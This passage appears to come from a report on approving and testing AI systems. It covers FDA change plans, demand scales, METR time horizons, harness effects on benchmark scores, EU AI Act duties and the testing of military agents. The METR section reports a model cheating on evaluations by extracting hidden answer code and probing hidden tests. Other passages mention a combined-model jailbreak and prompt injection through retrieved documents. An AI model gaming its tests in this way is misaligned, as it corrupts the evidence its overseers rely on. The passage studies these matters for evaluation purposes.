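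A trial of this size can't settle the question through collisions alone. If each of the 15 cars covered 40,000 miles in the year, the total would be 600,000 miles. Even with no injury crashes, that would show only that the injury crash rate was below five per million miles, at 95% confidence, and only for cars with a driver. The takeovers are more informative. For each one, Wayve could simulate what its system would have done next, and an independent assessor could check a sample. The simulation would also need testing, especially how it models pedestrians and other drivers.

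| | Waymo | Tesla Robotaxi | Wayve with Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service area | 14 US cities in September 2026, with larger areas in some since October | Six cities in Texas and Florida, plus the Bay Area | London except its airports |
| Person in the car | None in its driverless service | None in most cars outside the Bay Area | Licensed driver |
| Published driverless record | 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | 3.1 million miles to 18 October 2026 | None yet, since the service is supervised |
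| Injury crashes counted | Those involving a Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault | Those in which the robotaxi made first contact | None without a driver |
| Conditions with little evidence | Snow and freeways | Rain, highways, and pedestrians and cyclists | Any driving without a supervisor |

Tesla's and Wayve's broad training may well reduce the effort of entering each city, but the published evidence doesn't yet show that it reduces the driverless testing needed there. Tesla's own report, for example, covers 2.1 million miles in Austin but only 46,262 in Miami.

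### Agreeing on changes in advance

Waymo uses its own safety framework to decide whether a software release is ready, and uses crash data as a check afterwards. US regulation of medical devices is more formal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a maker to include a *predetermined change control plan* with its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes described in it without a new submission.

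The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts.

1. A *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the maker intends. It also says whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will receive the same one.
2. A *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance.
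3. An *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

If an update fails its criteria, the maker may not release it under the plan. The plan also does not cover new intended uses, changes it does not list, or changes the maker tests by methods other than those in the plan. These changes fall under the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission.

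An early example is Caption Guidance, software that tells a person holding an ultrasound probe how to move it to get a usable image of the heart. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, before the new law, but its rule for this class of device already requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must state how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For changes within its scope, it must give the test metrics, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis.

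The original evidence included *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use* (Narang et al., 2021), in which eight nurses without ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists found that 98.8% of the scans were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

If the maker retrained the part of the software that estimates image quality, for example, it could compare the new estimates with cardiologists' judgements of stored scans. But the software's advice affects where a nurse moves the probe next, so stored scans cannot show whether nurses would still obtain good images. A sound protocol would specify when a new trial with users is necessary. Guiding scans of another organ would be a new use and would need a fresh application.

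For the rescue service, a plan of this kind could allow the developer to retrain the detector on new daylight images from the approved region, provided the retrained detector passed a stated test. The plan could also cover dusk, with separate trials and limits. Extending use to snow would need a new decision if nobody had thought to list it. A change plan therefore removes delay only for foreseen extensions.

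Small losses in performance can also add up over repeated updates. Suppose a plan lets each version be up to half a percentage point worse than the previous one, to allow for chance. After ten updates, the detector could have lost five points without breaking the rule. Feng, Emerson and Simon call this decline "bio-creep" in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). Comparing every version with a fixed minimum, as well as with its predecessor, prevents losses from accumulating in this way.

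Each test can also pass an unacceptable update by mistake. If the chance of this is 5% and the developer submits 20 unacceptable updates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Stricter tests or a limit on the number of attempts would reduce this. The tester also needs fresh cases from time to time, because a developer who repeatedly sees results on the same images will gradually fit the model to them.

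### Systems that keep learning

All these arrangements assume that a version stays fixed between updates. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes *learned AI*, which stays fixed after training, from *learning AI*, which continues to change in operation. Aviation authorities approve a design before it enters service and then control changes to it. Learned AI can fit this process because engineers can test a fixed version and treat the next one as a change to the design. A learning system can depart from the approved design in flight, and two aircraft of the same type can end up with different systems after meeting different conditions.

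Porter and colleagues advise the Department of Defense not to pursue systems that update themselves during operations. They argue that "continuous learning" is a misleading name, because the system could change for the better or the worse. A system that keeps changing needs continuous testing of both its new and old skills. Updating during operations may also bring little benefit, because current methods need so much data and a single vehicle or drone collects experience only in real time. Porter and colleagues cite OpenAI's game-playing system, which took 10,000 years of simulated play to reach a level that a person typically reaches in 10,000 hours.

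They would instead have each system record unusual cases. Developers would check the data, retrain the model periodically, test it, and share one new version across the fleet. The hypothetical drone service could do this each spring with the previous year's alarms, so that every drone would benefit from a snowfall only one had encountered.

If somebody insists on continuous learning, Porter and colleagues suggest checking the system at several levels, as is done with human operators. A unit would run a simple test often, an expert would run a more detailed one less often, and the programme would periodically return all systems to a formally tested version. The simple test would reliably catch only large failures. If a crew checked the detector on 20 stored images each week, a version whose miss rate had risen from 1% to 10% would still get every image right 12% of the time, and one whose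 miss rate had risen to 2% would do so 67% of the time.

The authority could instead approve the updating process, so that every version it produces counts as approved. This would preserve more of the benefit of adaptation, and the authority would not have to examine every update. But it would require evidence about the whole population of versions the process produces. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of updates are acceptable, the tester would need 29 independent updates that all passed a full test. With monthly updates, that would take almost two and a half years. The updates would not really be independent either, because each starts from the one before, and the result would stop applying if the system began receiving a different kind of data.

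Even with a good record, up to 10% of versions could be unacceptable, so each version would still need a test before release. If the required test is 299 trials without a miss, monthly updates need 3,588 trials a year and daily updates need 109,135. Ten drones that each learn separately would need ten times as many. Running the trials on stored images is cheaper, but it doesn't test new conditions or how the operator responds to new behaviour. Software agents that keep memories between tasks raise the same problem, since their behaviour can change without a new version number.

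Approving a process for updating a system is therefore reasonable when updates are infrequent, every version passes a fixed test before release, and the owner can restore the previous version. Such a process closely resembles a predetermined change control plan. The case for approval is much weaker when the system changes during use, because the version in operation may never have undergone the test. The rescue service could still let a copy of its detector learn during the season, as long as the crews saw only the boxes drawn by the approved version.

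## Predicting results on untested tasks from what the tasks demand

Staged approval widens an envelope one listed condition at a time. This works for the hypothetical detector, which always does the same job, but less well for a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that answers written requests, because users may give it kinds of task that nobody has tested. Some researchers therefore describe tasks by what makes them hard. They rate the demands of each test task and use the system's successes and failures to estimate its ability on the same scale. They then predict success on a new task by comparing its demands with the system's ability. If the predictions are good, testers can apply a test result to tasks that nobody listed, and can still explain why it should hold for them and where it should stop holding.

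### A curve linking ability and difficulty

The usual formula comes from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating the ability of people who answer questions and the difficulty of the questions:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

*P* is the probability of success, θ is the system's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. The slope *a* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. When θ equals *b*, *P* is 50%, so a system's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

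Suppose a tester rates how well hidden each walker is, from 0 (standing in the open) to 5 (almost buried in bracken). The invented detector finds half of the walkers rated 4, and its other results fit a slope of 2. The curve then gives 98% success at level 2, 88% at level 3 and 12% at level 5. Nobody has flown the detector over an orchard, but if people in orchards mostly rate 3, the tester can predict that it will find about 88% of them. The approval could name a level of concealment, which a crew can judge from the vegetation, instead of a list of terrains. The prediction will be wrong if orchards are hard for another reason, such as dappled light that breaks up the outline of a body.

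### Eighteen scales for language models

A system that answers questions about chemistry, law and other people's motives needs more than one scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure features that make a task harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in published sources, where a model might have memorised the answer. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the task. A separate measure, unguessability, corrects for lucky guesses. For a question with four options, it is 75%.

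Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5 or above", and every level has a written description and three examples. In one well-known puzzle, Sally looks for her marble in the basket where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it. This puzzle might rate 4 on the scale for understanding other minds and 0 on the scale for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a joint rating for each question. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. People can therefore understand the scales, although this agreement doesn't show that the ratings determine success.

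The researchers then tested 15 models from three families. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they followed these steps.

1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions for Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers at each level.
3. Fit a logistic curve and find the level at which it crosses 50%. For Llama this was 4.3.

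Llama answered 62% of these questions correctly. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times, its score would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3. This is an advantage over an ordinary score, which depends on the mix of questions. The owner still needs an operating profile to work out how often the model will fail in service.

A tester who knows a system's level on all 18 abilities can explain a predicted failure. For example, if a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the second ability is too low because the task demands 4 and the system has only 2. To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model to estimate its chance of success from a question's demand ratings. They compared these models with predictors that use the question's text directly.

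The predictor that used the ratings separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative on familiar kinds of question, and its predicted probabilities were closer to the actual success rates. It did substantially better than the alternative on tasks and benchmarks left out of training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the scales being general, since a predictor that works from text can pick up cues that are useful only in one benchmark.

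That is the best direct evidence for the approach. But the left-out tasks came from the same collection of published text benchmarks as the rest, so the test covered only tasks similar to the others. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026, but no independent team appears to have published a replication of its predictions by early December that year. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller test sets that need less computing, not to predict success on a new kind of task.

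### Do the scales capture what matters?

The method makes the same prediction for any two tasks with the same ratings, but Zhou and colleagues note that a small variation in a task can lead to a very different outcome. If a model fails whenever a document gives dates in an unusual order, and the ratings don't change with the order, the prediction will be wrong. The method replaces a long list of conditions with a short list of demands, but people still write the list and could leave out an important demand, just as snow on the ground was missing from the invented detector's table.

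Testers also have trouble separating the effects of demands that usually occur together. In the 20 benchmarks, questions that require abstraction nearly always require logical reasoning too. If a model fails these questions, testers have few others that could show which demand was responsible, and a new task might involve only one of the two. Most of the benchmarks also require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so there is less evidence about those abilities.

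The first version of the scales applies only to text, and its top level combines everything rated 5 or above. A model that rarely fails at that level has no measurable 50% point until somebody writes harder questions. The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so this limit matters more for current models.

### Human time as a single scale

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, rates tasks on a single scale, the time they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve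 to the agent's results, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty, so each doubling of the time adds the same amount of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues would call this scale "volume". They separate it from skill because ten easy sums take longer than one and offer more chances for a mistake, but don't need more skill. METR reduces this effect by leaving out work that a team could easily split up. It would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

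Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. These two figures are enough to predict its success rate on a two-hour task.

1. The horizons are 289 and 27 minutes. The ratio is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings.
2. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, and at 50% they are even. The slope is therefore *a* = ln 4 / 3.42 = 0.405 per doubling.
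3. Two hours is 1.27 doublings shorter than 289 minutes, so θ − *b* = 1.27.
4. *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.405 × 1.27)) ≈ 63%.

This prediction applies to two-hour tasks like those in the suite, run with METR's agent software and scoring. It also depends on the version of the suite. METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new horizons were inside the old confidence intervals.

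The 63% is also an average over tasks that may differ greatly. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour task would learn more from running the agent on it a few times than from the curve.

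### When the scoring rule moves the horizon

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways. The last column below applies Claude Opus 4.5's slope to GPT-5.6 Sol, only to illustrate how much the choice among the three affects a prediction.

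| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 39% |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 65% |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Over 80% |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an authority that wants the work done by permitted means. But it may understate what the model could do if cheating were impossible, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

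Demand scales measure what a system can do, but the cheating shows that its inclinations also affect the result. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of Zhou's co-authors, describes extending the method to such propensities as future work. Until then, reports of a horizon should include the rule for scoring cheating and the number of attempts it affected.

Even without cheating, a horizon estimate becomes imprecise when a model solves nearly every task in the suite. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the suite had too few tasks the model couldn't do. METR warned in May that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

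On 20 November METR published newer results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The new suite includes much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates, so the tasks' difficulty is less certain.

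### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Predictions from human time assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They allowed any relation between human time and difficulty for AI in which difficulty never falls as time rises, and estimated a separate difficulty for each task. Human time was a good guide to difficulty overall, but among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems.

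Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out data better than the straight line. Claude Opus 4.5's two-hour prediction lies outside the flat region, so the interpolation is reasonable. But both horizons used to make it come from a curve that does not account for the flat region, and using that curve to predict success on a five-minute task would be much less reliable.

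The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's value. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change their doubling time by less than 10%. Such an error would matter little for tracking progress, but more for predicting success, because a tester needs the horizon itself.

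If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were 2.3 times shorter or longer and the slope stayed the same, its predicted success on a two-hour task would be 51% or 73%. The error would largely cancel out if the tester timed the new task the way METR does, because both times would be wrong by the same factor, but not if the two-hour figure came from the owner's own staff. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, so an experienced employee may finish the same work much sooner.

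Predicted success rates can depend heavily on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A 40-hour horizon with Claude Opus 4.5's slope would imply about 82% on a three-hour task. If three hours for an OpenAI employee were equivalent to 30 for a contractor new to the project, the prediction would fall to 54%, much closer to the reported 46%. The comparison is rough because the slope comes from another model and OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate.

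In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that different units explain the whole gap. He calculates 80% horizons on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, whereas earlier estimates of the difference between contractors and experts went up to tenfold. However, his benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general index of capability, so they are stronger evidence against extending METR's measured horizons to newer models and ordinary work than against the horizons themselves.

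The kind of task matters as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The two kinds may also differ in average length, but a single time horizon would hide most of this variation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers work such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found that time horizons outside software grew at a similar rate but differed in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

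Work that needs judgement is harder to place on the scale. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic, partly because few involve scarce resources and none involves other agents. METR agrees that agents do worse on messier work, and included some in its November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design evaluations for METR's own use, and that staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

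Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall when testing six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capability. An index can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to whether any of them can do a particular job, so approving a model for a role requires testing it in that role.

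Nguyen and Fithian found that how long a well-specified software task takes people helps to predict whether AI will succeed at it. That relationship is unreliable for work with different instructions, colleagues or standards of success. Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, but that is too harsh a judgement for a tester's narrower purpose.

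### Where averages are not enough

An approving authority often needs a failure rate far below 50%. If a tester extends Claude Opus 4.5's curve to 99% success, the task length falls to about seven seconds, but that figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would greatly change the result.

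Zhou and colleagues' curves have the same weakness at the easy end. No questions at level 0 or 1 were left for Llama's natural-science curve, so its predictions at those levels come from the formula. Yet language models can solve very hard mathematical problems and still get some basic arithmetic wrong.

A tester could easily miss such errors. Suppose an assistant has an ability of 4 and the slope is 2. The curve predicts that it will fail 0.25% of tasks at level 1. If it also misreads one request in a hundred regardless of difficulty, its true failure rate there is about 1.2%, about five times as high. At level 4, the misreadings lower its success rate only from 50% to 49.5%. Tests near the limit of its ability, which are best for estimating that ability, would hardly reveal the problem.

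Adding a ceiling below 100% to the formula would describe these errors, but the tester would still need many easy tasks to find the ceiling. Demand ratings define which tasks count as easy, so the tester can sample from them. The authority could approve the assistant for requests rated 2 or lower on every scale. As with the detector, 299 random requests of this kind without a failure would support an average failure rate below 1%, whatever the shape of the curve. A monitor would also have to rate incoming requests and pass the harder ones to a person, and it would need its own tests.

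## General-purpose models and agents in a bounded role

Demand ratings limit a language model's use by how hard a request is. An approving authority can also limit it by role, approving one job for named users with stated sources and powers. Suppose the hypothetical rescue service wants a search planner to go with its detector. A general-purpose language model would read the emergency call, the forecast and the maps, check where the drone has flown, and suggest which hillside to search next. It would also keep notes between shifts for new coordinators to use. This planner is an agent because it chooses and carries out a series of steps before it answers. The model's maker did not build it for mountain rescue, so the service has to work out what evidence would support this use.

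### Purpose in European law

The EU AI Act ties the duties on *high-risk* systems to an *intended purpose*, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider has to test the system against measures and thresholds that suit this purpose. The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many kinds of system. Its maker mainly has to document how it trained and tested the model and pass on what those firms need to know. Makers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but none of these duties requires evidence that the model can plan a search.

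An organisation that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties. Suppose the rescue service buys an assistant for writing up search reports, then uses it to decide which emergency call gets a team first. The Act lists setting priorities for emergency dispatch as a high-risk use, so the service would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and have to test it accordingly. The original maker would have to help with information and access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A change that stays outside the high-risk categories does not transfer the provider's duties, even if it makes every earlier test irrelevant, so the authority needs its own rule for changes of purpose.

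The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act does not cover systems made only for military use.

### Testing the system people will use

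A system includes everything built around the model, such as document search, filters, tools and sometimes other agents. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), explains why the difference matters. A model that makes things up might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service system built on it might invent a refund policy or pay the wrong refund. The institute's procedure, adapted from a Singapore government testing kit, would look like this for the hypothetical planner.

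1. **Identify the risks.** The tester lists what the planner can do, how each feature could fail, which failures the safeguards miss, and how much harm would follow. This determines how much testing to do.
2. **Build a realistic environment.** The tester reaches the planner the way coordinators do, with the same tools, filters and stored notes. Simulated crews receive its messages, so no test can send a real team up a mountain.
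3. **Choose representative cases.** Past searches are better than multiple-choice questions about navigation. The cases should cover different topics, difficulties and ways of asking, including hostile ones.
4. **Measure the outcome and how the planner reached it.** Fixed rules can check whether it read the forecast. Experts, or a second model acting as a grader, judge whether its advice was sensible.
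5. **Analyse the failures.** The tester breaks the results down by type of case and reads the logs to find causes.
6. **Set thresholds.** Some failures are unacceptable at any average score, and the developer has to fix them. Elsewhere, the tester can compare the planner with an earlier version, a similar system or a person.

Monitoring continues after release, and the test cases become a regression set for later versions.

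The procedure keeps testers from mistaking a high place on a public leaderboard for evidence of fitness for a particular job. However, the institute offers no trial showing that systems tested this way fail less often, and it acknowledges that results for different deployments are hard to compare. The rule for unacceptable failures also needs a number. If the planner must never message a missing walker's family but does so in one test, repairing it and passing that test once proves little. After 299 fresh runs with no failure, the tester could claim a failure rate below 1%, which would still allow up to 20 such messages in 2,000 runs.

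### One model under two harnesses

The *harness* is the software that feeds a model its inputs, stores what it keeps between steps and carries out its actions. It can change a result more than the model's own settings do. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an unusually clear case of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

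| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 percentage points. With the Provider Adapter, results vary by only about three points across all effort settings. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

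TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including its own, soon compared Astra's higher score, 99.9%, with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was misleading because the lower score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness matters for Sol. Retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled its scores.

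ARC Prize now publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's tools. The rescue service needs the result for the harness its coordinators will use, which may be neither of these. Its test report should name the harness and its settings alongside the model, just as the detector's report names the camera. ARC Prize also warns that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, so even a score near 100% doesn't carry over to open-ended work.

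Combining models can also change the result. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of attempts to get unsafe output, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than a planning system, but it shows that separate tests are not enough to approve a combination of models.

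### What military testing assumes

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues ask how much confidence existing test methods can justify for agents in *command and control*, the work of directing forces towards a mission.

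The researchers screened 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. A practice counted only if its description showed what the tester examines, at what stage of the system's life, and against which criterion. The researchers then identified what each practice assumes about the system being tested, keeping an assumption only if a description stated or directly implied it. They compared the resulting eight assumptions with seven properties of agents and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

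| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behaviour into classes | It composes new sequences of actions |
| They can specify its inputs in advance | It chooses sources while it works |
| Its tools and connections stay fixed | It can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory links one trial to another |
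| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version number |
| Its objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Its parts behave together as they did alone | Agents respond to messages that no tester wrote |
| An operator can understand it and step in | It may act too fast, or change too much, to follow |

Richard and colleagues think the weakest part of an assurance case for an agent is the inference from test results to behaviour in service. A programme can complete every required test and report even when the system in service no longer resembles the one that was tested.

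The study has important limits, most of which its authors state. They tested no agent, and inferred the eight weaknesses from documents and the general properties of agents. The figure of 240 therefore indicates how widely they searched and isn't a count of demonstrated failures. Classified programmes may already have better methods, and public documents tend to omit the informal skill of test crews. The researchers used a dozen interviews to help interpret the findings, but chose the participants through personal relationships. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. They also leave out methods for testing whether an operator can supervise an agent, although the operator is part of the test article.

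### Why sources, tools and memory upset a test plan

The detector receives whatever the camera captures, whereas an agent partly decides what it will receive, which makes its results harder to explain. In one of the study's fictional scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and chooses which sensors to query about the gaps, so the system under test partly determines how complete its own information is.

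Suppose the invented planner gives bad advice in 4% of daytime tests and 12% of night-time ones. It relies mostly on sightings from other walkers by day and on phone-location records at night, so the tester can't tell whether darkness or the phone records caused the extra errors. Further runs that make the planner use each source both by day and at night might give these rates.

| Time (invented figures) | Sightings | Phone records |
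|---|---|---|
| Day | 4% | 11% |
| Night | 5% | 12% |

The phone records are the problem, so a night-time ban would have been the wrong remedy. But forcing the planner to use a particular source changes the behaviour under test, so the final error estimate still has to come from runs in which the planner chooses its sources freely. Richard and colleagues recommend logging where every input came from and when, though they accept that this can link errors to sources without fully proving the cause. Checking the format of incoming data is also not enough, because a language model may treat text in a retrieved document as an instruction.

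Tools cause a similar difficulty. Over ten steps, an agent with six tools can call them in about 60 million different sequences, and an agent with eight can call them in more than a billion. Many of these sequences are pointless or equivalent, so the count overstates the testing needed, but an approval for six tools is little evidence of what the agent will do with eight. In the study's coalition scenario, a new nation's system joins the network with its own classification rules and chain of authority. The list of connections that the tester approved is then out of date, and so is the understanding of who is responsible for what.

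If the tester clears the invented planner's memory before each of 299 runs, the runs are independent, but they only test the planner as it would be in its first hour of service. If the tester keeps the memory, an early error such as a note that "the north path is closed" can spoil dozens of later runs. A compromise is to save the memory at 12 points in the season and run 25 tests from each, but those 300 runs include at most 12 independent samples of memory. Even if all 12 were sound, up to 22% of the memory states that arise in service could still be bad, at 95% confidence.

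In the naval scenario, the agent carries its picture of the sea from one watch to the next without marking which entries are observations and which are its own inferences, so the relieving officer can't tell them apart. No rule calls for another test, because the software version hasn't changed. Freezing the agent's memory in the state that testers approved would solve this, but would also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

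Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and giving it a sample of the same live inputs, to see how far the two have diverged. The tester first needs to know how much an unchanged agent varies between runs. Suppose the invented planner suggests the same hillside in 17 of 20 identical runs in spring. If the version with a summer's notes picks it in 14 of 20, chance could easily explain the difference. A fall to nine would be hard to put down to chance, because two equally consistent planners would differ by this much only about 2% of the time. Variation between runs can be large in practice. The study cites a review of ten recent ways to coordinate agents, seven of which reported gains smaller than that variation. Even a clear divergence may mean that local knowledge in the notes has improved the planner's choice, so an expert still has to judge the new advice.

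### A role as an operating envelope

Richard and colleagues reject a broad claim that an agent is safe or effective and look for narrower claims that evidence could support. One is that the agent is trustworthy in a bounded role and context, such as giving advice on a stated kind of plan. They borrow the idea from automated driving, where developers declare an operational design domain (ODD) and then sample scenarios from it. Testers can then define coverage relative to the declared domain, even though nobody can list everything the agent might do.

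For an agent, the description has to include its powers as well as its surroundings. The invented planner's envelope might contain these entries.

| Item | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Role | Suggest the next search area to a trained coordinator |
| Sources | The call record, the forecast, the service's maps and the drone's log |
| Tools | Read those sources and draft messages |
| Memory | Notes on the current search, until it ends |
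| Needs approval | Any message to a crew |
| Excluded | Ranking emergency calls, medical advice, contact with families |
| Expiry | After six months, or on any change to the model, harness, sources or tools |

The expiry row follows the study's proposal that an authority put a time limit on evidence and name somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

Richard and colleagues give two reasons why the driving model transfers poorly to command and control. First, a driving developer can specify the ODD fairly well in advance by weather, road type and speed, but the contested conditions of military operations are hard to specify this way. Second, military operations are adversarial in a way that driving is not.

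An adversary undermines the statistics as well as the wording, because an opponent who finds a condition where the planner is weak will try to make it common. The relevant figure is therefore closer to the error in the worst permitted condition than to the average. Mountain weather does not adapt to exploit the planner's weaknesses, so the rescue service can rely more on averages. It still has trouble describing its use case, because searches differ in ways that a table of terrain and weather does not capture, such as a family's unreliable account of where the walker was going.

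### Judging the whole sequence of actions

The study also suggests that testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. In its example, an agent proposes two transfers of military units: one moves a maintenance team between support areas, and the other moves the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force advances. A tester who sorts outputs by type would put both under "unit transfer" and might examine only the harmless one.

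The tester therefore has to judge the *trajectory*, the full sequence of searches, tool calls, messages and changes that leads to the answer. The invented planner might suggest the right hillside after reading yesterday's forecast, but that run should not count as a success. Some requirements can be written as rules about order, such as "read the current forecast before suggesting a flight", which a program can check on any run, however the planner words its advice.

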